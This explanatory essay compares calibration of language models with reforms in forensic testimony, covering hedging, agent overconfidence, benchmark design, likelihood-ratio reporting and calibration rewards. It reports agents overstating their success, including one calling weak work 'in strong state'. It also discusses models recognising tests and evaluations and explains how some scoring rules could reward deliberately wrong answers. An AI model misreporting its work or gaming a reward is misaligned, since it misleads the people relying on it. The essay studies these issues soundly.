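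Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that this rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in its successor, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Newer models aren't always more cautious, however. On the same older set of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), which left the overall score unchanged (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

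A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Neither the benchmark nor the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose can show whether a model's wording is calibrated.

### How the answer format changes the result

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tests how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, expresses doubt in three formats. In a typical story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The answer is certain if the story rules out the other two boxes, but the model should express doubt if the story rules out only one of them. The researchers gave the model 300 uncertain cases.

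| Format | How the model could express doubt | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | Completing a sentence with "might be" instead of "is" | 14% |
| Abstention | Answering "I don't know" | 27% |
| Numeric | Rating its confidence below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The 80% may be an overestimate. In the numeric format, the researchers asked the model only for a rating, not an answer, so a 5 could mean that the model was certain the story didn't settle the question. But they also found that the numeric format differed from the others inside the model. Strengthening 20 internal features associated with doubt corrected 32 of 34 errors in the verbal format and 30 of 82 in the abstention format, but only 1 of 241 in the numeric format.

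Mazzaccara and colleagues ran the model without step-by-step reasoning, and they cite evidence that reasoning and greater size both reduce overconfidence. Their percentages therefore can't be applied to the leading models. The comparison still matters for benchmarks such as *ConfidenceBench* and *Humanity's Last Exam*, which ask models to state their confidence as a number, because most users see that confidence expressed only in words.

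### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model may not use hedges such as "probably" consistently. In May 2026, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions from different fields. The researchers had each model answer the same question repeatedly and measured how often the new answers agreed with the original. They took this agreement as the model's internal confidence and averaged it for each hedge. A model that uses "probably" consistently should have about the same average for it in every field.

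When the researchers applied GPT-5's averages to new questions, the averages were off by a mean of 11 percentage points on questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averages were off by less, 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all went with similar levels of confidence, so there was less room for error.

For most models, the order of expressions from least to most confident was similar across subjects. Much of this similarity came from sentences with no hedge. When the researchers left those out, the average correlation between the orders fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user may therefore learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains. Agreement between a model's answers also doesn't show that they are accurate, because a model can repeat the same mistake every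 time.

Some hedging may not reflect doubt about any particular claim. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people. The models' essays had twice the density of what he calls performed hesitancy, meaning gestures towards complexity or uncertainty with no stated basis. But the prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, and the human writers received no such instruction, which could account for some of the difference.

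### Agents that expect to succeed

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files and editing code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and, at different points, had another copy of each model estimate the chance of success.

| Model | Tasks completed | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after the work |
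|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The models' stated confidence fell during the work, but by about the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. It rose again after the work, perhaps because the finished code looked plausible. Estimates made before the models wrote any code separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, although the differences could be due to chance.

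Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad code, so the new wording made it more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad code than for good, but with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

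A single percentage doesn't show what an agent is unsure about. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report their doubts about the next action separately from doubts about what the user wanted. The agents became better at recognising requests that lacked important details.

Agents also express confidence without being asked. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research, quotes an agent that described its work as "in strong state" when its average result was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method. Few calibration tests would record this claim, because the agent stated no probability.

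### Comparison with forensic tests

The answer key to a benchmark can be wrong, whereas firearms researchers know which gun fired a test bullet because they fired it themselves. An independent review in 2025 suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be incorrect, and the exam's organisers partly replicated the finding. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, so it appears overconfident. Khaitan and colleagues had no answer key, so they relied on computer-checked proofs. Even then, two solutions didn't count because the written problem omitted a condition the original mathematicians intended.

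Tests of models and of forensic examiners both differ from ordinary work. People rarely give a chatbot four options and ask for a percentage, just as evidence rarely reaches a crime laboratory in a test vendor's packaging. One advantage of model benchmarks is that each result applies to an identified model that anyone can use, while the results of black-box studies are anonymous. But a benchmark result applies only to the version and settings tested. On *ConfidenceBench*, for example, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.117 with standard reasoning effort and 0.141 with low effort.

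Testers must decide how to score a model's refusal to answer, a problem much like the dispute over inconclusive findings. *ConfidenceBench* counts a refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence, since leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. But most refusals on the questions about books were due to copyright rather than doubt. Refusals due to safety rules can affect scores much more. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a science test in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the reported accuracy from 93% to 56%. A refusal due to a safety rule doesn't show whether a model can recognize questions it would get wrong, so testers need to record why a model gave no answer.

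Error rates for fingerprint analysis don't apply to handwriting analysis, and a model's results likewise need to be separated by subject. Small samples make this difficult. With 50 questions on a subject and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and repeating the same questions doesn't enlarge the sample. Checking many subjects for overconfidence also turns up patterns that are due to chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, without a correction for this, 40 to 95% of the behaviour patterns reported by several automated search methods were false.

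### Models that recognise a test

Fingerprint examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Models can also detect signs of a test, and in alignment evaluations, which look for unsafe or deceptive behaviour, they sometimes write that they may be in one. These remarks don't concern factual calibration, and a model that makes them won't necessarily answer differently. To interpret them, we would also need to know how often the model makes such remarks in ordinary use.

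A calibration test is probably easy for a model to recognise, because few users ask for an answer as a letter with a percentage confidence. Recognising the test might lead a model to guess more if its training rewarded accuracy on similar questions, or to state more careful probabilities if its training rewarded calibration.

Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. That suggests the models hadn't gained much from seeing the published questions in training, but they could still have recognised both sets as test questions. Researchers could study the effect of this recognition directly by asking the same factual questions with and without a line saying that someone will grade the answers. If they changed the whole format instead, they couldn't separate that effect from the format effects that Mazzaccara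 and colleagues found.

### What a blind test would require

The Houston laboratory's quality staff studied how real evidence arrived before they disguised test samples as casework. Testers planning a blind test of a chatbot would likewise have to study real requests first, including their typing errors, missing details and follow-up questions. They would then write similar requests with answers they could verify and send them through ordinary accounts in the public app, so that the model had its usual instructions and tools. They would have to spread the requests out, because hundreds of factual questions from one new account would look like a test. They would also need new questions for each round in case the earlier ones had entered the training data.

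The testers couldn't ask the model for a percentage, so they would have to judge its confidence from its wording. They could sort its answers into plain statements, hedged answers and refusals, then calculate how often the plain and hedged answers were right. They could also show the answers to people who didn't know the facts and ask them how likely each was to be correct. Comparing these estimates with the model's accuracy would show whether its wording misleads readers. If about 90% of the plain statements were right, the testers would need almost 400 of them to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points, and the same number for each subject they reported separately.

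Outsiders could do much of this testing without the developer's help, though that is harder in a crime laboratory because only the police and other agencies submit evidence. The developer, however, has the records of real requests and may be able to see reasoning that users can't. It could check whether the model mentions that a request might be a test more often for planted requests than for real ones. If the model does, the test isn't properly blind. The check could miss cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down.

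With users' permission, testers could also check a model's answers to real questions instead of planting their own, so the model would have no test to recognise. PCAST ruled out casework as a way to measure forensic error rates because examiners rarely learn the truth, but a tester can often look up a date or a drug dose after the conversation has ended. Such a study would leave out questions whose answers nobody can verify, and the testers would have to choose which conversations to check before seeing how confident the model sounded.

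## How the rules for forensic reports and testimony were rewritten

Forensic reformers also had to decide what examiners could tell a jury. In Europe, laboratories moved towards reporting how strongly their findings supported one side's account over the other's. In the United States, after the FBI's hair review showed how far testimony could go beyond the science, the Justice Department banned certain phrases and some judges began to limit what examiners could conclude.

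### Banned phrases

An early reform targeted the phrase "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", which experts used when giving their opinions. In March 2016 the National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers and laboratories stop using it. The commission argued that no scientific field defines how much certainty is "reasonable", so witnesses decide for themselves. The phrase is even harder to interpret when the opinion is itself a probability, as when an expert is reasonably certain that a hair probably came from the defendant.

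The Attorney General acted on the advice that September. The Department of Justice's *Recommendations of the National Commission on Forensic Science* (2016) directed the department's laboratories to ensure that examiners did not use the phrase, and directed prosecutors to avoid it unless a judge or a law required it. The commission had also wanted government lawyers to argue in court that the phrase was unnecessary and misleading, but the memo did not order them to do so.

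Little research supported the ban. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Uncertainty Ahead* (2018), no study had determined whether the phrase misled jurors, and there was no evidence that dropping it would change what they inferred. A mock-jury experiment published two years later found no clear difference in convictions. The ban applied only to federal laboratories and prosecutors. Lawyers in state and local courts still used the phrase daily, though very few states required experts to use it.

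The department then wrote fuller rules for each forensic field, called the Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports. The earliest on its list, for fingerprints, took effect in September 2018. A 2020 revision, described in Duke Law's *New DOJ ULTRs* (2020), barred examiners from basing an identification on the "uniqueness" of a print or claiming a common source "to the exclusion of all other sources".

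The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023) contains the same bans. It also prohibits firearms examiners from:

- claiming that their methods are infallible or have a zero error rate
- claiming absolute or "reasonable" scientific certainty, unless a judge or a law requires the latter phrase
- giving a statistic without relevant data
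- citing the number of examinations in their career as a direct measure of accuracy

If similar rules had applied to hair examiners in the 1980s, they would have prohibited two of the three types of error that the FBI's reviewers looked for. Arnold Melnikoff could not have given his 1 in 10,000 figure, and Michael Malone could not have cited his 10,000 comparisons as proof of accuracy. The third type was naming a single source, which the firearms rules still allow.

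### The dispute over "source identification"

A firearms examiner in the department may report a source identification only if the bullet or cartridge case agrees with test samples in class characteristics, such as calibre, which many guns share. It must also agree in enough fine marks that the examiner "would not expect to find that same combination" in another source. As in the fingerprint rules, the examiner must consider the chance of a different source negligible.

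Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, call these rules openly illogical. An examiner may conclude that a bullet came from the defendant's gun, but may not say that it came from that gun to the exclusion of all others. A bullet that came from one gun can't have come from another, so the permitted statement implies the forbidden one.

The rule makes more sense as a limit on how examiners describe their evidence. The phrase "to the exclusion of all others" may suggest to a juror that someone checked the other guns, but the rules state that an identification isn't based on a comparison with all other firearms. A juror who hears only that the examiner "identified" the gun may also assume this. The rules don't require examiners to give the definition of "identification" in court or to tell the jury how often examiners make mistakes.

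The definition also moves from a likelihood ratio to a conclusion about the source without the prior odds this requires. The likelihood ratio is described by the statement that the marks give "extremely strong support" to a common source, and the conclusion is that the probability of another source is negligible. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, give the example of a database search in which any of 100,000 guns is equally likely to have fired the bullet. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 for one gun raises its odds from about 1 to 100,000 to only 1 to 10. Even a ratio of one million would leave odds of 10 to 1, or a 9% chance that another gun fired the bullet.

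The examiner can call the chance of another source negligible only by assuming that other evidence has already narrowed the set of possible sources. In court, it is the jury's job to decide how far that evidence narrows it.

### Checking what examiners say in court

Written rules for testimony have little effect unless someone checks that examiners follow them. The Department of Justice's *Testimony Monitoring Framework* (2024) requires the department's laboratories to have an evaluator check whether an examiner's testimony followed the uniform language and stayed within the limits of the method. The current version took effect in February 2025. The evaluator can attend the trial, watch it remotely, or use a recording or transcript, and should generally finish within 30 days. Attending or using a recording avoids the problem of missing transcripts that GAO found at the FBI Laboratory.

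The evaluator must consult the lawyer who called the examiner before declaring a serious failure, because a judge may have ordered the wording. But that lawyer is usually a prosecutor, who may prefer the testimony to stand. Each agency also chooses its own criteria for compliance, so a statement that fails at one laboratory might pass at another.

If the agency finds a failure, it must tell that lawyer and one of its own lawyers. The framework doesn't require it to inform the defence, although prosecutors have separate disclosure duties. Laboratories don't have to publish their monitoring results either, so outsiders can't tell from the existence of monitoring how often examiners comply. A published count of the testimony checked and the rules broken would let outsiders compare current examiners with those in the hair review.

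The monitoring covers only people who testify for the department. State and local laboratories can adopt the same language, but the department's rules don't bind them. According to the firearms document, different terminology used elsewhere is not necessarily wrong.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

When experts stop claiming scientific certainty, jurors still need to know how much weight to give a match. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, or ENFSI (2015), published a guideline that uses likelihood ratios to express that weight in every forensic field. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) says the network was working to introduce this approach in nearly sixty laboratories. The Dutch institute had used it in all its departments since 2010.

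Under the guideline, the examiner begins with two competing propositions, usually the prosecution's account and the defence's. Where possible, the examiner writes down the likely findings and their probability under each account before looking at the evidence. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that the prosecution's account predicted whatever turned up. The examiner then runs the tests and reports the likelihood ratio.

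For example, the police allege that a suspect kicked in a double-glazed window. If he did, the examiner would expect many glass fragments from both panes on his clothes. The examiner finds only two, both matching the same pane, but must still assess these findings against the allegation that he kicked the window. If the examiner asked only whether the two fragments came from that pane, the result might be a high likelihood ratio that ignores the missing glass, which counts in the suspect's favour.

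The report can give the ratio as a number or use a verbal scale, but it must at least indicate the order of magnitude. ENFSI offers this scale as an illustration, with two ways of phrasing each level:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition | Alternative phrasing: the findings are … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No help in addressing the issue |
| 2–10 | Weak | Slightly more probable |
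| 10–100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | Far more probable |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable |

ENFSI anticipated the weak-evidence effect and tells examiners to add an explanation when readers might take "weak support" for one side as support for the other.

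Laboratories may choose their own terms and ranges, but each must use one scale for all its fields, so that "strong" means the same for glass as for DNA. The same words can still have different meanings in different countries. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the guidance for England and Wales, uses "much more probable" for ratios in the hundreds, while ENFSI's alternative phrasing uses it for ratios in the thousands. A lawyer who reads reports from both systems could easily misjudge a finding by a factor of ten.

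The European scale can also be used to question the Justice Department's definition of an identification, which uses the phrase "extremely strong support" without attaching a number to it. On the European scale, that phrase means a ratio of more than a million. Ypma's ratio of about 109 for bullet identifications is near the bottom of "moderately strong". The ratio may be higher in ordinary casework, but it would have to be about 9,000 times higher to reach a million.

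### Numbers without data

ENFSI lets examiners without a database estimate the probabilities from experience, as long as they express them as numbers between 0 and 1 and can justify them from documented work. The Forensic Science Regulator is stricter about what reaches the court. An examiner who relies on experience alone may use a phrase from the English scale, but nobody may convert it back into a number. The examiner must also tell the court about the lack of data and warn that other experts are likely to differ.

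An examiner's phrase may suggest far stronger evidence than the comparison provides. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) tested this for examiners who compare photographs of faces. It reanalysed several proficiency tests and a large black-box study, using the spread of examiners' answers on each pair of photographs to place the pair on a single scale of similarity. Comparing how often same-person and different-person pairs fell at that point gave a likelihood ratio.

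In the black-box study, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs. The highest ratio for any pair was about 27, which ENFSI would call moderate support. For that pair, 30 of the examiners chose "strong support" for the same person, the top of their scale. From all their data, Aggadi and colleagues conclude that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude.

Those examiners used a seven-point scale without ENFSI's numbers, so they did not break the European guideline. The study included only eight different-person pairs, and the researchers had chosen pairs partly for their difficulty. With more typical strangers, who look less alike, the ratios could be higher. But a laboratory could check its own verbal scale the same way, by collecting its examiners' answers on known samples and finding out whether "strong support" corresponds to a ratio in the thousands.

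### Whose likelihood ratio?

Even with good data, the expert's likelihood ratio may not be the right one for a juror. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) argue that Bayes' rule describes how one person should update a belief, so the likelihood ratio has to be that person's own. The theory doesn't justify a juror multiplying personal prior odds by an expert's ratio.

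The difficulty arises mainly in the bottom half of the ratio. If the defendant didn't leave the trace, someone else did, and the probability of the findings may depend on who it was. The juror's ratio is therefore

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(E\mid H_p)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

where $H_j$ is the proposition that person $j$ left the trace, and $w_j$ is the probability the juror gives to that person if the defendant is innocent.

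Suppose a bootprint at a burglary matches the defendant's boot, and 1,000 other people could have committed the burglary. Ten are workmates who wear the same company boots and would certainly have left a matching print. Each of the other 990 has a 1% chance of owning boots that match. An expert who treats all 1,000 people as equally likely to be the burglar gets a ratio of about 50. A juror who has heard that the burglar knew the company's alarm code might think that, if the defendant is innocent, there is an even chance that a workmate did it. For that juror the ratio is about 2.

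They have different views of the alternatives, and neither has made a mistake. An expert who knows only about boots can't know what the juror believes about the alarm code. Experts can also disagree about which statistical model to use, and Lund and Iyer point out that even career statisticians can't objectively identify the right one.

They propose keeping likelihood ratios but having experts calculate them under many sets of assumptions, from restrictive to broad, and report the range that each set produces. In the bootprint case, the jury would hear that the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 50, depending on how much suspicion falls on the workmates.

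Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, replied that the likelihood ratio is the only logical way to value evidence. Their argument, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good, doesn't use decision theory. Let $x$ be the probability of the evidence under the prosecution's proposition and $y$ its probability under the defence's. Assume that the value of the evidence is some function $f(x,y)$. Now add an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, which has probability $\theta$ under both propositions. The combined evidence has probabilities $\theta x$ and $\theta y$, but an irrelevant fact shouldn't change its value, so

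$$f(x,y) = f(\theta x,\theta y)$$

The equation holds for every $\theta$ only if the value depends on $x/y$ alone. For example, if $x$ is 0.8 and $y$ is 0.2, a coin toss reduces their difference from 0.6 to 0.3 but leaves their ratio at 4.

The argument is a good reason to use a ratio instead of some other measure. But it doesn't address Lund and Iyer's main objection, because the expert's 50 and the juror's 2 are both likelihood ratios.

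Other defenders reply that a ratio already reflects the expert's uncertainty, so adding a range makes no sense. That may be true of the expert's own beliefs, but it doesn't help a juror whose beliefs differ.

The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. ENFSI tells examiners to consider how much the ratio changes with different probabilities, and to warn that new information about the case may change it. The Forensic Science Regulator expects experts to assess whether the range of other experts' opinions would be narrow, medium or broad. An examiner who followed this advice in the bootprint case would at least tell the jury that the ratio of 50 was calculated as if the workmates were no more likely than anyone else. A juror could then see which way to adjust it, though perhaps not by how much.

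### What judges will admit

In American federal courts, a judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the jury may hear an expert's testimony. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the rule's conditions. One condition is that the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts. This burden of proof wasn't new, but the drafting committee found that many judges had been leaving such questions to the jury.

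In its accompanying note, the committee says forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty, or a reasonable degree of scientific certainty, if their method is subjective and could therefore be wrong. Examiners who compare features may draw only inferences that a reliable use of the method can reasonably support. The judge should also receive an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. But the committee tells judges not to "nitpick" an expert's wording in search of perfection.

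The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* page cites another line from the note, which says the amendment imposes no new, specific procedures. The department concluded that its rules needed no changes, and in January 2026 it still listed the August 2023 firearms document as current. Leaving the rules unchanged is reasonable for the certainty phrases, which the department had already banned. But a judge could still find that the studies don't support a source identification.

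Maryland's highest court had reached a similar conclusion under state law a few months before the amendment. In *Abruquah v. State*, decided in June 2023, a firearms examiner had testified without qualification that bullets from a murder scene came from the defendant's revolver. The court ruled four to three that the trial judge should not have allowed this testimony, and ordered a new trial. The majority accepted that examiners can reliably say whether the marks on bullets are consistent with a particular gun, but did not think the studies showed that examiners can reliably say the gun fired them.

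The majority was particularly concerned about the many inconclusive answers in the black-box studies and how often examiners disagreed with one another or with their own earlier answers. The dissenting justices thought the trial judge had acted within the judge's discretion.

Firearms examiners dispute the court's concern about inconclusive answers. Monson and colleagues, who ran one of the studies the court examined, count these answers as acceptable and think the error rates they measured may be an upper limit for casework. If they are right, the court overestimated how often an examiner's identification would be wrong.

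Examiners can also fairly object that "consistent with" understates strong evidence. The phrase is equally true of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 and one with a ratio of 1,000. The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to avoid it when the defence has offered no account, because the findings may be just as consistent with an alternative. The Maryland ruling replaced an overstated conclusion with wording that doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. In mock trials, "consistent with" produced about as many convictions as an outright identification. A likelihood ratio based on error-rate studies would give jurors more information than either wording, if they could use it.

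### Categorical opinions in the international standard

ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025), usually called ISO 21043-4, is a standard for interpreting findings in all forensic fields. It requires examiners who evaluate competing propositions to assess likelihood ratios. In the University of Twente's *Interview with Didier Meuwly*, Berger, a forensic scientist who helped write the standard, traces its central principle to the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré argued more than a century ago that an expert can't determine from the handwriting alone how probable it is that a given person wrote a document.

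NIST, the US standards agency, says the standard is voluntary. But the *addendum to response to EA-4-23* (2025) reports that European accreditation guidance now refers forensic laboratories to it, so accredited laboratories may find it hard to ignore.

A separate clause allows a categorical opinion, such as that a bullet came from a particular gun, only if the examiner judges that "it would be impossible to obtain the observations if any alternative proposition were true". The denominator of the likelihood ratio is then zero and the ratio is infinite, so any prior odds above zero lead to certainty. The clause is therefore more coherent than a rule that lets examiners round a small probability down to zero.

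Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that examiners can almost never meet this condition honestly. A firearms examiner has usually compared the bullet with only one gun or a few. To call every alternative impossible, the examiner must also dismiss every untested gun, and the standard gives no method for justifying this. A fingerprint search has the same problem, because the database doesn't include everyone, so the best candidate in it may not be the source.

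Error-rate studies can't establish impossibility either, because a study with no false identifications can't show that the true error rate is zero. Kotsoglou and Biedermann therefore think the clause depends on the examiner's confidence, and summarise it as "It’s unscientific to claim ‘certainty’, unless you feel sure." They also object that an examiner who decides how much doubt to ignore takes over the role of the judge or jury.

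The standard adds that examiners must not express categorical opinions as statements of fact. Its supporters can see this as a reminder that the examiner may be wrong. Kotsoglou and Biedermann consider it a contradiction, because an examiner who calls every alternative impossible has already claimed to know the fact.

The best argument for the clause is that it suits some conclusions well. A bullet that is too wide for a gun's barrel can't have come from that gun, and a likelihood ratio would only complicate an obvious exclusion. The standard's example of a categorical opinion is an exclusion. An identification could also qualify if only five guns could have fired the bullet and the examiner ruled out four. But read strictly, the clause would prevent most identifications that firearms and fingerprint examiners now make.

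Kotsoglou and Biedermann acknowledge this reading but consider it idealistic. They report that categorical conclusions are still common in these fields. They also cite *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) for the concern that a test based on human judgement is open to bias. For example, an examiner who already believes the police have the right gun may find it easier to call the alternatives impossible.

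The guidance for England and Wales limits this risk by listing when a categorical opinion is suitable. Examiners may use one to exclude a source or to classify a material, such as a drug that has reacted as expected in several independent tests, and they must state the remaining uncertainty. But the guidance is inconsistent about how certain examiners must be. Its glossary says the observations must be "impossible" under the alternatives, while its advice on classifying materials requires only that no alternative be "plausible".

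The difference also matters for the Justice Department's examiners. They may report a source identification when they consider the chance of another source negligible. Under the international standard, they would have to consider it impossible for any other gun to have produced the marks, which is very close to the claim their department forbids them to make.

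## What could change in how models are trained and how they answer

To make testimony more careful, a forensic laboratory has to retrain its examiners one by one and then check what they say in court. A developer can change a model's wording for every user by changing what training rewards. The hard part is finding a reward that is higher when confidence is justified than when it isn't.

### Removing the reward model's bias

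Leng and colleagues, who showed that reward models favour answers with high confidence ratings, tried retraining the reward model. They took existing pairs of chosen and rejected answers and added a request for a confidence rating to each prompt. Then they made two copies of every answer, one with a random high rating and one with a random low rating, and trained the reward model further with this loss:

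$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $h$ a high rating and $l$ a low one. The loss falls when the reward model scores the chosen answer higher with the high rating than with the low one, and does the opposite for the rejected answer.

The method reuses raters' choices, so nobody has to look up which answers are right. But raters sometimes choose a wrong answer, and the reward model then learns to favour confidence in a mistake. Leng and colleagues used only pairs of answers with clearly different scores, which should make this rarer.

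They then trained a Llama 3 model with the repaired reward model and tested it on school mathematics problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its calibration error was 6.4 percentage points lower than after the same training with an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Its scores on a test of conversation hardly changed. When it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, the repair lowered its calibration error by about 5.6 points, but the error was still 84 points and the model got only about one problem in eight right.

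Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and computes the score from that. The researchers gave it the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the internal states for the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the plain ones, and rescaled the difference to length 1. The result, $\mathbf{p}$, is the direction in which a hedge moves the internal state. For a new answer with state $\mathbf{h}$, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

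$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the whole component disappears, and the reward model computes its score from what is left.

All five reward models then penalised hedges less. Each model still scored plain answers higher than hedged ones on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, but it now scored hedged answers higher on questions where it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

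The correction was harder to get right for explicit confidence labels ("low", "medium" and "high"). Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at a correction strength of $\alpha = 1$ but fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at $\alpha = 1$, apparently because that model's preference for high confidence contained some information about which answers were right, and the correction removed it along with the bias. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

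Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on what users read is unknown.

### Rewarding an accurate percentage

Leng and colleagues also tried leaving the reward model alone and adjusting its score. During training, a program removes the confidence rating from an answer and the reward model scores the rest. If that score is $\hat r$, the running average of recent scores is $\bar r$, and the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 is $s$, the answer earns

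$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 with 90% confidence and 0.9 with 10%.

On common-sense questions, Llama's calibration error was 0.173 after ordinary training and 0.046 with the adjusted score, with almost the same accuracy. But its ratings did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Under both methods, a right answer was rated higher than a wrong one about 58% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. The improvement in calibration therefore probably came from lower ratings overall.

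The formula gives a model no reason to state moderate confidence. The reward is linear in $s$, so a model does best by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average.

The squared error that the Brier score averages avoids this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted it from the reward for checkable answers and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

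$$R = a - (c - a)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $c = p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. On the bridge question, which the model gets right six times in ten, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 100% gives 0.20, and stating 30% gives 0.27. If the penalty were the distance between $c$ and $a$ instead of its square, the average penalty on this question would be $0.6 - 0.2c$, and the model would do best by claiming certainty.

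The formula also rewards accuracy. A model that states the true probability earns $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

This second property depends on the penalty having a limit, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A model could escape the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the squared penalty this earns nothing, while an honest attempt at the bridge question earns 0.36. The logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, has no upper limit. With it, the honest attempt would earn

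$$0.6 + 0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.07$$

and the deliberately wrong answer would pay better.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often justified. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets of questions.

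| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other collections | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated miscalibration on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the base model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. When the model answered such a question several times, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers sometimes added up to more than 100%.

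Most of the gain came from the penalty in the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its own uncertainty before giving a percentage reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

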